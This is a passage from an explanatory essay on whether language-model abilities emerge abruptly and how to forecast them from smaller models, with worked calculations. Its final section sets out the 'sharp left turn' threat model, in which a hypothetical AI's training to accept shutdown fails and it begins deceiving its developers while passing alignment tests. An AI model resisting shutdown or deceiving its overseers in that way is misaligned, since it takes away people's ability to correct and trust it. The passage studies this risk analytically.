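accuracy = p^L = e^(−L(c/N)^a).

(Errors aren't really independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but the approximation reproduces the published graphs fairly well.) For a ten-token answer the numbers are:

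| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance of a fully correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 0.03 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

A model whose per-token accuracy rises from 0.5 to 0.8 makes fewer than half as many errors per token, but it still gets only 11 per cent of answers right. Most of the visible gain comes later. Small tests make the early progress even harder to see. At a per-token accuracy of 0.5, a model gets about one answer in a thousand right, so it will usually score zero on a test with 200 questions. The third factor is the shortage of large models, which leaves a wide gap in the graph where the score is rising.

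The jump in GPT-3's addition scores, the most famous in the literature, is roughly what steady improvement would produce. The formula implies that −ln(accuracy) falls as a power of N, whatever the length of the answer. This quantity was 4.6 at 6 billion parameters and 2.5 at 13 billion. If it kept falling at the same power, it would be 0.34 at 175 billion, which means an accuracy of 72 per cent. The actual accuracy was 80 per cent. The 4.6 is based on an accuracy of 1 per cent at 6 billion, which is an upper limit, and using 0.1 per cent instead raises the predicted accuracy to 92 per cent. The curve was drawn in hindsight through two points, so it isn't much of a forecast.

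The formula also lacks the sharpening that physicists look for in a real transition. A magnet's transition gets sharper as the number of spins grows. A longer answer only shifts the formula's curve towards larger models, since L(c/N)^a equals (cL^(1/a)/N)^a. The curve keeps the same shape on the usual graph, which has model size on a logarithmic axis.

### Testing the objection

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested the idea on arithmetic. They asked four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. With all-or-nothing scoring, accuracy on the longer answers rose sharply with model size. When they scored the same outputs by the number of tokens that would have to change to make each answer correct, the improvement was gradual. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest model did better than chance. Accuracy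 also fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer, as p^L implies.

The case for arithmetic is fairly strong because these predictions could have failed, but it rests on only four models, with none between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, a 26-fold gap. Four points are too few to establish whether a curve is smooth or sharp.

They then turned to BIG-bench and used its own emergence score, which is the range of a model family's results divided by a typical step between one model and the next:

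(highest − lowest) / √(median squared step),

with a minus sign if the results get worse. A family scoring 2, 3, 4, 6 and 50 per cent gets about 30, while one scoring 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 gets 4. The formula uses the order of the model sizes but not the distances between them, so a steady improvement can get a high score if one gap in size is very wide.

An ability that really emerges should do so under any reasonable way of scoring it. Schaeffer and colleagues found possible emergence under at most 5 of BIG-bench's 39 preferred metrics. In a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei labelled by hand, two metrics accounted for over 92 per cent of the cases. One was exact match, and the other was a multiple-choice score that gave credit when the model put its highest probability on the correct option. That share is striking, but its significance depends on how often researchers use the two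 metrics at all. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues replaced the multiple-choice score with the Brier score, which measures the squared error in a model's probabilities.

They also warned that a few jumps would probably appear by chance, because BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families. That makes some 88,000 combinations, though they give the total as about a million.

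"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also describes creating jumps on purpose in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any. One family of networks compressed and reconstructed photographs, and its error fell steadily as the networks got larger. When the researchers counted only the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. This proves that scoring can produce the effect, but not that it produced every published example.

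The NeurIPS machine-learning conference gave Schaeffer and colleagues an outstanding paper award. Stanford HAI's article *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* suggested that the worry about unpredictable models could perhaps be set aside. Schaeffer and colleagues were more careful in their paper, writing that language models may still have emergent abilities and claiming only that some of the reported ones appear to be mirages. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

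### When only a complete answer counts

One reply accepts the calculation but questions its relevance to safety. A ten-digit code with one wrong digit does not work, and a program with one wrong line may not run. If the harm requires a complete answer, the all-or-nothing score is the right one, and the danger does rise steeply even though the underlying skill improves steadily. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the best metric depends on what people care about. A developer who wants warning can use both scores, since the gradual score can show that the all-or-nothing score is about to rise.

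A low score may not be reassuring, because an attacker can try more than once. A model with a 0.7 probability of getting each token right gives a fully correct ten-token answer only 3 per cent of the time. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in a hundred is 94 per cent. Someone who could easily check which answer worked would already have a useful tool while the graph of scores against model size still looked nearly flat.

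### Thresholds that survive smoother scoring

Wei and colleagues replied that a lack of partial credit was "at best an incomplete explanation", because several of their examples were multiple-choice tests, which don't require a long answer to be entirely right. Schaeffer and colleagues answer that multiple-choice scoring is discontinuous too, because a question changes from wrong to right when the correct option becomes the most probable. That would produce a leap if every question changed at the same model size. But on a test with thousands of varied questions, the changes should be spread over many sizes, so their argument about multiple-choice tests is weaker than the one about long answers.

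The best evidence for a real threshold comes from *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), which plots test scores against loss instead of model size. The researchers trained more than 30 models, from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 sets of questions. Models of different sizes that had reached the same loss got nearly the same scores. For most tasks, the scores of different models did not fall on a single curve when plotted against computation.

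On eight of the twelve tests, scores improved steadily from the start. The other four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and a set of math word problems in English and in Chinese. On all four, models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then their scores climbed gradually. Scores on a reading test with a very similar format improved steadily, which suggests that the models weren't merely learning how to answer an exam question. Du and colleagues think the four tests are simply harder.

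They checked the two exams with smoother scores. The probability that a model gave to the correct option also stayed at the guessing level until the same threshold. The Brier score did improve earlier, but they argue that this improvement was empty. Consider a model that always picks option A with complete certainty. On a four-option test it has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that gives every option a probability of 0.25 scores

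0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75,

which is much better (lower is better), although neither model knows anything about the questions. Only a score below 0.75 shows knowledge. Du and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the LaMDA results, and conclude that only the largest model had beaten guessing, so the jump was still there. That part depends on their guess about how Schaeffer and colleagues had scaled the numbers.

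The evidence from the exams seems good. MMLU has 14,042 questions, so chance variation in a guessing model's score is only about 0.4 percentage points, and accuracy probably improved little while scores stayed flat at 25 per cent. The mathematics results are less certain, because those tests require an exact final answer and Du and colleagues did not repeat them with a smoother score.

Even so, Du and colleagues found the start of a gradual climb rather than a sudden jump. If the analogy with physics holds at all, the climb resembles a continuous phase transition. The four tests would have given a developer some notice once the climb began, but none before. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models on at most 500 billion tokens each, and all of them stayed close to chance.

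A threshold in loss can be converted into a threshold in size. With a fixed amount of training data, the loss follows

loss = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α,

where L∞ is the part that no increase in size can remove, and N₀ and α are constants fitted to the data. A threshold at loss η therefore corresponds to N = N₀(η − L∞)^(−1/α) parameters. This is useful only to someone who knows η, and Du and colleagues found their value by training models past it. The value also depends on the training text and on how the developers divide it into tokens, so 2.2 means nothing for another company's model. Nor, they add, is there any guarantee that larger models will have further thresholds.

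### Whether a test score can reveal a new phase

A third group of critics thinks both sides have been using the wrong concept. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) approach the question from complexity science, which studies how large systems of interacting parts organize themselves. They use "emergence" much as physicists do, to mean a simpler large-scale description that still predicts what a system will do, and complain that most of the literature on language models uses the word to mean a sudden improvement.

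They list five conditions, at least some of which should hold before anyone uses the word "emergence": the system reorganizes internally as components are added, a rapid change such as a phase transition allows a new description of it, it compresses information internally, it encodes that information using new basic elements, and it uses abilities from one task on another. Checking most of these requires looking inside the network.

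Krakauer and colleagues object to treating "scale" as a control parameter because, unlike temperature, it isn't a single quantity. It stands for an enormous body of interdependent text, a network's evolving parameters, or both. Water molecules also follow the same simple rules in every sample, whereas training adjusts each of a network's parameters individually, using information that people put into the text. Krakauer and colleagues call systems like water "knowledge-out" and systems like neural networks "knowledge-in". They would hardly call an ability emergent if training had in effect programmed it into the network.

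For the same reason, they say, test scores can't show that a network has entered a new phase. A high score might come from memorized examples or a shortcut. A sudden rise in scores might also have an ordinary cause, just as a computer program can fail until a programmer adds the last missing loop and then work perfectly, without any new kind of organization. They find more promising evidence in studies of networks' internal workings. In one, researchers trained a model only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, and it apparently formed an internal representation of the board. They are cautious about this result too, because later work suggested that the representation might be a large collection of rules of thumb.

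This standard is partly open to dispute, since temperature also summarizes an enormous number of moving particles. Temperature is a good control parameter because two pieces of iron at the same temperature behave alike, however they got there. Parameter count fails this test, since, as Du and colleagues note, Meta's LLaMA with 13 billion parameters outperformed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU. Loss comes much closer to passing, at least among models trained on the same text. It is still an odd control parameter, because a developer can't set it directly the way an experimenter sets temperature.

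The claim that outside behaviour is never enough also seems too strict. People distinguished ice from water long before anyone knew about molecules, and physicists identify phases by large-scale measurements such as density and magnetization. The better objection is that exam scores differ from these measurements, because nobody has a theory of how MMLU scores should behave on either side of a transition.

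Krakauer and colleagues conclude that the evidence for emergence is incomplete, which is reasonable by their definition but offers little reassurance about safety. In their example of the missing loop, a system goes from useless to fully working in one step without emergence. A dangerous ability that appeared this way would be just as harmful whether or not the network had found a more compact description of the world.

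### Smooth change and useful forecasts

Surveys still present both positions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives Wei's definition and then Schaeffer's objection. The objection has mostly held up on the question of suddenness. A steep rise on an all-or-nothing test is not good evidence of an abrupt change in the model, and performance improves gradually above the thresholds that Du and colleagues found. Nobody has shown that every ability behaves like this, but anyone who claims that an ability appeared suddenly now has to rule out the scoring, the size of the test and the gaps between models as explanations.

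A smooth curve can still be hard to extrapolate, because long answers magnify small errors. If a task needs 100 correct tokens in a row, a model that gets 98 per cent of tokens right succeeds 13 per cent of the time, and one that gets 99 per cent right succeeds 37 per cent of the time. An error of one percentage point in forecasting per-token accuracy would therefore change the predicted success rate by a factor of nearly three.

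The forecaster also has to choose the right quantity to follow. Wei and colleagues saw the loss improve on their six tasks, but said this did not let them predict the scale at which the scores would rise. A smooth measure can even mislead. Du and colleagues discuss an earlier study in which models gave steadily more probability to the correct answers on BIG-bench. The same models also gave more probability to the wrong answers, and the two probabilities separated only near the end of training.

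All of this assumes that a test for the ability exists. A developer can't extrapolate a curve for an ability that nobody has thought to test, even if it is improving smoothly.

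## Forecasting a capability from smaller models

Suppose every current model scores at chance on a test of some ability, and a developer wants to know, before training a larger model, whether it will pass. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) named this problem emergence prediction in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* and wrote that nobody had a method for it. Extrapolating a score that has already begun to rise is much easier, and they reported that OpenAI had done so for GPT-4 using models trained with a thousandth of the computation.

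### Moving the threshold by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on examples of one task. A model that fails at a task when it sees only a few examples in its prompt may succeed after fine-tuning, and with more fine-tuning data, weaker models succeed too. The threshold at which models begin to succeed therefore falls as the amount of data grows. Snell and colleagues measure these lower thresholds in small models and extrapolate from them to the threshold for models without any fine-tuning.

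They plot the score on a task against the model's loss L, and fit a flat line that turns upwards at a threshold E:

score = B + A × max(E − L, 0).

B is the score from guessing and A is the slope of the climb. Fine-tuning on D examples moves the threshold, and they describe the movement by

E(D) = k(log D)^α + C,

where k, α and C are fitted constants. Setting D to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt gives the forecast. To use invented figures with α = 1, suppose the threshold is at a loss of 2.10 after fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, 2.00 after 1,000 and 1.90 after 100. It falls by 0.10 with each tenfold cut in data, so for a prompt with five examples it should be about 1.77.

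Snell and colleagues fitted the formula to versions of a 3-billion-parameter model, OpenLLaMA, saved partway through training. They checked the forecasts against its 7- and 13-billion-parameter siblings. On all four tests the forecast was within 0.1 of the true threshold. They then left out the most capable of the small versions to see how early the method would still have worked:

| Test | Content | Lead in training computation |
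|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | Math word problems | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday reasoning | 1.9 times |

A forecast that extends to four times the current training computation gives a year's notice if a company quadruples its computation every year. It doesn't cover the next model if the company increases computation tenfold between models.

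The margin of 0.1 is also fairly generous. Snell and colleagues applied the method to APPS, a hard programming test on which Meta's LLaMA 2 models solved less than 0.2 per cent of problems. They put the threshold at a loss about 0.15 below that of the 70-billion-parameter model, and estimated that reaching it would take about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. At that scale, an error of 0.1 in the loss would change the parameter estimate by a factor of roughly two and a half. Many of their errors on the other four tests were much smaller than 0.1, and because loss falls faster with size in small models, the same error there corresponds to a smaller factor. Meta never released a larger LLaMA 2, so the APPS forecast is untested.

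These were good results for 2024, and they show that a model scoring at chance can still contain information about where the threshold lies. But Snell and colleagues compared several formulas for E(D) on the same four tests, so predictions on a fifth might be less accurate. They also warn that fine-tuning may help less with tasks that combine many skills, such as the multi-step tasks given to AI agents.

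### Predicting one test from others

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, trained no models at all. They gathered the scores of 77 public models from 21 families on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Models that do well on one such test tend to do well on the others. A single weighted average of the scores accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the variation, and three such averages for about 97 per cent. Ruan and colleagues treat these averages as a short list of underlying capabilities, S, and assume that

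ln(score / (1 − score)) = β·S + α,

S = θ ln C + ν,

where C is training computation. The constants θ and ν differ between families, because some developers get more capability out of the same computation, but β and α are the same for every model.

The first equation describes an S-shaped curve. Each time its right side rises by 1, the score moves one step along a sequence such as 2, 5, 12, 27, 50 and 73 per cent. Such a curve can easily look like a jump when there are only a few models per family. A forecaster with dozens of models can use scores of 2 and 5 per cent to work out roughly where the steep part will come.

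Ruan and colleagues fitted the curve to 47 weaker models and used it to predict how 30 stronger ones would do on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent, including unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. For the two arithmetic tasks, they had to leave more of the stronger models out of the fit, because so many already had near-perfect scores that prediction would have been trivial. The forecasts were accurate, and much better than forecasts from computation alone.

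They also published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September on 20 newer models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The predictions remained accurate. This is better evidence than the original test, since nobody could have adjusted the formulas to suit models that did not yet exist. The evidence for AI agents is weaker. The formula predicted GPT-4's scores on two collections of agent tasks from the scores of less capable models, but the check involved only two unseen models on one collection and one on the other.

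However, the method requires the new model's scores on the standard tests, and once the model exists, a forecaster could just give it the remaining test. To forecast before training, the forecaster has to predict S from computation with the second equation. Ruan and colleagues found that this relationship was close within each family, but the forecast then depends on two extrapolations and on the developer keeping the same training recipe.

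### From computation to loss to score

A third approach splits the problem in two. One first predicts the loss of the planned model, and then uses the relation between loss and score in existing models to predict how it will do on the task. For the first step, researchers usually fit a curve of the form

L = L∞ + P/N^p + Q/T^q,

where N is the number of parameters, T is the number of training tokens, and L∞ is the loss that would remain at any scale. For the second, Samir Gadre and colleagues fitted an exponential curve in 2024.

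Du and colleagues found that models with the same loss get nearly the same scores, which supports using loss to forecast scores. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, cite work from 2025 in which this also held across different architectures and ways of dividing text into tokens, as long as the training text was the same. But they also cite their own earlier study, which found reliable trends in as few as 39 per cent of tasks. The second step still needs a model that has already passed the threshold, unless Snell's fine-tuning method can supply the threshold, as it did for APPS.

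Even a small error in the threshold can matter. If p and q are both 0.3 and a developer increases parameters and data together, the removable part of the loss falls as computation to the power −0.15, so halving it takes about a hundred times as much computation. A 10 per cent error in the removable loss at the threshold therefore changes the forecast of the computation needed by a factor of about 1.9.

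Lourie and colleagues used small models to test how far ahead the first step can predict. They fitted the loss curve to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and used it to predict the loss at 268 million, which is eight times the size of the largest model in the fit and takes about 60 times the computation if data grow in proportion. The prediction was good, but only after they had tried 256 combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, at each size. With 4 or 16 combinations, they could not see the curve at all.

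Small models need this much tuning because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent of random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best possible loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. The chance of finding a setting that good in four random tries is 28 per cent for the smaller model and 73 per cent for the larger. An experimenter who tuned carelessly would make the small models look worse than they are and distort the trend. Some past failures to extrapolate from small models may have come from poor tuning, which better experiments can fix.

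Lourie and colleagues find that forecasting beyond about a factor of ten in size remains difficult even with tuning. Estimates of L∞ vary widely from one sample of runs to another, including when the fitted curves agree near the data. For example, two invented curves might both give a loss of 4.0 for a small model and 3.5 for one with ten times the computation, while one levels off at 1.7 and the other at 2.0. With another tenfold increase, they differ by less than 0.02, too little to notice. But the first reaches a loss of 2.5 at about 2,000 times the computation of the larger model, and the second at about 6,600 times.

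The same uncertainty affected their comparison of two designs for the network's normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside it in a workable range. They predicted that one design would overtake the other beyond the sizes they had tested if each had its own L∞, but not if both shared the same value.

The study tests capability forecasting only indirectly. It supports extrapolating loss over a moderate range, but Lourie and colleagues do not claim to predict new abilities. Their advice is for researchers who want to improve a model while keeping its training text fixed. The method depends on a link between loss and ability that no longer holds if a company changes its training text between models.

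### Why the wrong answers matter

Many forecasts use multiple-choice tests, where the connection between a model's results and the computation used to train it weakens at some step in the calculation that turns the model's probabilities into a score. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) looked for that step in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* A year earlier, Rylan Schaeffer and a different group had argued that scoring creates many apparent jumps.

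The probability of the correct answer usually rises steadily as models grow, but the score depends on whether that probability exceeds the probability of every other option. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a four-option question a probability of 0.4. The model is right if the remaining 0.6 is spread evenly, because each wrong option then gets 0.2, but it is wrong if all 0.6 goes to a single wrong option.

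Making a model larger can therefore raise the probability of the correct answer without raising the score. Suppose three models of increasing size give the correct answer probabilities of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04, and give the most likely wrong answer probabilities of 0.012, 0.03 and 0.035. The first two models fail and the third succeeds. Someone who saw only the first two would find that the correct answer had doubled in probability but fallen further behind the wrong one.

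Schaeffer and colleagues measured this with five model families and twelve sets of questions. On ARC Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, the raw log-probability of the correct answer correlated with computation at above 0.75 for about 90 per cent of questions. That share fell to about 40 per cent when they compared the correct answer with the other options, and fell further when they marked each answer right or wrong. Using the Brier score did not fix this, because it also depends on the wrong options.

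They argue that the shifts among wrong answers don't cancel out over a whole test. This is true in principle, because moving probability onto a strong competitor can change the result, while moving it between two weak ones doesn't. But they measured individual questions, and the average over a large test can still follow a steadier curve. They propose forecasting the probability of every wrong option on every question separately. The probabilities of right and wrong answers tend to rise together, which gives some hope, but wrong answers' probabilities vary by several orders of magnitude for the same probability of the right answer.

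### Training the same network hundreds of times

All of these methods assume that a model's size and training determine what it can do. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* by training the same small network 200 to 250 times at each size. They changed only the random seed, which sets the network's starting values and the order of its training examples. In one task, networks learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit ones. At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly failed.

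As the networks grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually and so did the average score, but the most common score leapt from low to high. An invented example shows how this works. Suppose a successful run scores 90 per cent and a failed one 2 per cent:

| Size | Share of runs that succeed | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 6% | 2% |
| 2 | 20% | 20% | 2% |
| 3 | 45% | 42% | 2% |
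| 4 | 70% | 64% | 90% |
| 5 | 90% | 81% | 90% |

No single network in this example scores 42 per cent. A researcher who trains one network at each size, as is usual, has a 65 per cent chance of seeing a single jump from failure to success, which could come anywhere from size 2 to size 5. About a third of the time, a larger network would fail after a smaller one had succeeded.

Zhao and colleagues also scored the runs with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer, and the runs still formed two groups. The split therefore did not come from the scoring, and a smoother score does not remove every jump. The size at which a jump appears is also not necessarily the size an ability requires, since networks with three layers sometimes learned the addition task, well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

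Some changes were still abrupt, though. Almost no runs succeeded with fewer than three layers, and the second group appeared suddenly at three. In another experiment, on forming English questions, even the average jumped from near zero to about 80 per cent when 10 per cent of the training sentences favoured the correct grammatical rule.

Zhao and colleagues could not afford to train large language models from scratch many times. Instead they took a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters, reset its last attention layer and output layer to random values, and trained it further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. With 10 per cent MMLU questions, the models split into two groups. One scored near zero because it had not learned the required answer format, and the other scored 25 per cent or more. A model three times the size learned the format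 every time. The effect can therefore occur in a real language model, but the experiment tested relearning a format, so it is weak evidence about how often a full training run would gain or miss a dangerous skill.

### Random timing in the Pythia models

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They studied ten training runs of the Pythia language models at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. In one test, the model sees a string of numbers, then the same string without its last number, and has to supply the missing number. All ten runs succeeded at both 160 and 410 million parameters, but some runs at smaller sizes never did. Larger models also learned the task earlier on average, though the timing varied between runs at every size.

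Baherwani and colleagues traced the change to attention heads, the parts of a network that determine which earlier tokens it draws on at each point. Around the time a model learned to repeat the string, one head began to attend to the previous token and another to the number it had to copy. They then took the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after the change and imposed them on the version saved just before it. This recovered most of the improvement, which is good evidence that the attention patterns were what the earlier version lacked.

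They also built artificial tasks in which they knew the right pattern. In one, each output depends on whether a certain subset of the input bits contains an odd or even number of ones. With 16 input bits, subsets of about half the bits were the hardest to learn, and with 32 bits the networks almost always failed to learn them within 10,000 steps. One likely reason is the number of possible subsets. There are 12,870 ways to choose 8 bits from 16, and about 600 million ways to choose 16 from 32. When the researchers nudged the network's attention towards the right bits, the network learned the task almost at once.

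The language tasks were simple, and each test used a single prompt. The change came at different times for different prompts of the same kind, so an average over many prompts would look more gradual than any one of them. Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether larger models gain more sophisticated abilities in the same way.

### Forecasting odds

If outcomes vary this much, a forecast should give the probability that a model of a certain size will have the ability. Researchers can measure the share of successful runs at small sizes and extrapolate it, and this share may begin to rise long before a typical run succeeds. A graph with one model per size would probably miss that warning. The method doesn't work below the minimum size, where no run succeeds, and above it many runs may be needed. If 5 per cent of runs succeed at some size, for example, it takes 59 runs to have a 95 per cent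 chance of seeing even one success.

For a company that trains one very large model, the forecast gives only the probability that the model will acquire the ability. The size at which half of all runs succeed is also a poor safety limit, because some runs succeed at smaller sizes. If ten companies each train a model with an independent 10 per cent chance of acquiring an ability, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one model will have it.

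Two groups of outcomes are not enough to show that a network behaves like supercooled water before nucleation, staying in a metastable state until a useful attention pattern forms by chance. The results would also fall into two groups if the starting values determined each run's outcome.

Waiting times would help to distinguish these explanations. Under constant conditions, nucleation implies that a run's chance of learning the task in the next thousand steps does not increase with the time it has already gone without learning it. Checking this would take hundreds of runs with a constant learning rate, and Baherwani and colleagues had ten at each size. One could also copy a run shortly before it learns the task and continue each copy with its training examples in a different order. Nucleation predicts that the copies will learn the task at widely scattered times. The run's earlier training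 must already have determined the timing if they all learn it at about the same time.

Researchers could also test whether attention patterns have something like the critical radius of an ice crystal. They would install a partly formed pattern and continue training, to see whether weak patterns fade and stronger ones grow. Baherwani and colleagues installed finished patterns in their language models, but only during testing, so their experiment doesn't show whether a partial pattern would survive training. They found that networks with more attention heads learned the artificial tasks better, and suggested that each head has an independent chance of forming the pattern. If so, doubling the number of heads should roughly double the rate at which runs succeed, just as doubling the volume of water doubles the chance that a crystal forms.

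## The sharp left turn

In the sharp left turn scenario, an AI system becomes competent in many new fields, and the training that had kept it safe stops working at about the same time. Forecasts from smaller models, by contrast, usually concern one ability at a time. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute named the scenario in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Later writers have sometimes described the turn as a phase transition, but most of Soares's argument is about what happens to the system's goals.

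### Soares's premises

Soares says he is summarizing his position more than arguing for it. Still, he gives enough reasons to set the argument out in steps:

1. At some point, an AI system will generalize far beyond its training. It will master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the world more or less on its own.
2. It probably won't need specific training for its most skilled feats, just as humans reached the Moon without evolving to build rockets.
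3. Many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, so they all push a system towards general competence. Soares calls this an attractor well.
4. The well has a free parameter, which is what the system is trying to achieve. No similar well pulls its goals towards the ones its developers prefer.
5. Almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to avoid being shut down, and this will override the habits that earlier training put in place.
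6. Therefore, alignment that held while the system was weaker will by default fail once its capabilities generalize.

The main evidence is a comparison between humans and other apes. Natural selection favoured apes that left more descendants, and gave them hunger and sexual desire, which worked well enough. Humans later became able to understand reproduction as a goal and pursue it deliberately, but they invented condoms so they could have sex without reproducing. Meanwhile, their capabilities grew so much that, with machines, they now travel faster, fly higher and carry more than any other species. Soares mentions several replies, such as that culture made the difference and AI systems will start out with ours, but doesn't answer them in the post.

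Soares distinguishes the turn from recursive self-improvement, which Yudkowsky compared to a chain reaction. Humans outstripped chimpanzees without being able to redesign their own brains. An AI could take the turn by improving itself, but Soares thinks the kind of general intelligence that humans have and chimpanzees lack would be enough.

To illustrate the failure, he imagines a company called OpenMind that trains AI systems in games to follow objectives written in English, to let certain characters remove them from play, and to answer moral questions correctly. This works, and the company concludes that alignment is easy. Then one system generalizes. Its training not to fool itself about bad situations still works, because accurate beliefs are useful for any goal. But its training to accept shutdown fails, and it may start deceiving the company.

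Soares expects systems to do better and better on alignment tests before the turn, and he thinks the results will create a false sense of security. This is also a no-warning claim, but it doesn't depend on how steeply capabilities rise. The tests would give no warning because they measure behaviour in conditions where good and bad goals lead to the same actions. The same limitation makes his view hard to test. He writes that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could systems passing certain capability thresholds without a turn, but he can't say what those thresholds are. He admits that sceptics may stay sceptical until it is too late, and calls this property of his model inconvenient.

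### The argument claim by claim

Krakovna, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1*, separated the scenario into claims that one can accept or reject independently:

| Claim | Content | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capabilities generalize to many domains without specific training in them | Yes |
| 1a | They generalize in all these domains at the same time | Optional |
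| 1b | They do so in a discrete phase transition, not continuously | Optional |
| 2 | Alignment techniques that worked before the transition fail during it | Yes |
| 3 | Humans can't prevent the transition or align the system in time | Yes |

Claim 1b uses "phase transition" loosely, to contrast with a continuous change. A phase transition can be continuous, as the magnet's is at its critical point.

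For claim 1, Krakovna and colleagues suggest several ways a system might start learning outside its training process, much as human culture develops outside the genes. It might write notes to itself, or training might produce a general method of learning that replaces special-purpose tricks. Claim 2 relies on the idea that general intelligence has a simple core and alignment doesn't. An alignment technique designed for the system's old way of thinking may not work on the new one.

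Claim 3 could come true in two ways. People might miss the transition because it is too fast or they aren't paying attention, or they might notice it but make too little progress on alignment. Only a very fast transition makes the problem impossible to notice, but people can run out of time even during a slow one.

A later note on the post compares it with a threat model that more researchers share. That model keeps claims 1 and 3, needs only a weaker version of claim 2, and drops 1a and 1b. So the people who introduced the phase transition into the argument think it raises the risk, but that a catastrophe could happen without it.

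### A bottleneck skill

Krakovna and colleagues offer a mechanism for claim 1b. A system might improve steadily at many skills while lacking one that they all depend on. When it acquires the missing skill, its existing abilities become much more effective all at once. One example they give is situational awareness, a system's knowledge of what it is and how people train and use it.

A small invented model shows what this mechanism can and can't do. Suppose a system already knows enough about law, chemistry and programming, but every useful project in these fields takes 50 steps, and at each step it has some chance of losing track of the plan. If it keeps track with probability b, it finishes a project with probability b⁵⁰:

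| Chance of keeping track at each step | Chance of finishing, in every field |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 8% |
| 0.98 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 61% |
| 0.999 | 95% |

The system goes from useless to good in every field at once, so the mechanism can produce the simultaneous gains of claim 1a. Either b or the training that raises b is a plausible control parameter. The share of projects the system finishes is a weaker candidate for an order parameter, because it is small at low b but never zero.

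However, adding more fields doesn't sharpen the change. The curve stays the same because each field depends on b and none affects the others. In the Ising magnet, the transition exists because neighbouring spins act on one another. If spins responded only to an external magnetic field, they would align gradually, with no transition. A phase transition in anything like the physical sense would require progress in one field to raise performance in others, and those gains to raise performance further in the first. That could happen, but it isn't part of the proposed mechanism.

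A developer can also test for a bottleneck directly by measuring the missing skill, or supply that skill from outside and see what the rest of the system can do. In 2022, researchers did something like this with PaLM on a BIG-bench logic task. PaLM stayed at the guessing level of 50 per cent at every size with ordinary prompts, but when the prompts led it to write out its reasoning, its accuracy rose smoothly with size from about 45 per cent to almost 100. The model had been improving steadily with size, and changing the prompts was enough to reveal this without further training.

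In that case the trigger was an input rather than a gradual increase in a control parameter, so the closest physical comparison is a seed crystal dropped into supercooled water. The comparison is weak because frozen water stays frozen when the seed is gone, while PaLM went back to guessing without the special prompt. Krakovna and colleagues describe another possibility, in which a system accumulates knowledge in a memory until it reaches a "critical point". The amount of stored knowledge would then be a proper control parameter, but they give no reason why a critical point should exist.

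### Could log-likelihood give a warning?

In September 2022, Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda argued in a short post that researchers might be able to predict sharp left turns. They started from the BIG-bench paper's finding that, on seven tasks, scores rose sharply at some model size although the log-likelihood of the correct answer (the logarithm of the probability the model gives it) rose smoothly. They suggested tracking the log-likelihood of deception or power-seeking in the same way, before any model was capable of them.

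Log-likelihood can detect changes that ordinary tests miss. Suppose three models, each ten times larger than the last, give a deceptive answer with probability one in a million, one in 100,000 and one in 10,000. Someone who reads a thousand answers from each will probably see no deception, but the log-likelihood of a deceptive answer rises clearly with model size.

A critic in the comments asked at what value one should expect the jump. Perez and Nanda had drawn smooth curves next to jagged ones, but had not named a point on any smooth curve from which a forecaster could have predicted the jagged one. They also hadn't shown the smooth curves for tasks on which scores stayed flat. If those look the same, a rising log-likelihood doesn't show whether scores will jump. The critic added that a smooth curve doesn't prove smooth change inside the model, because many small, abrupt changes can add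 up to a smooth curve.

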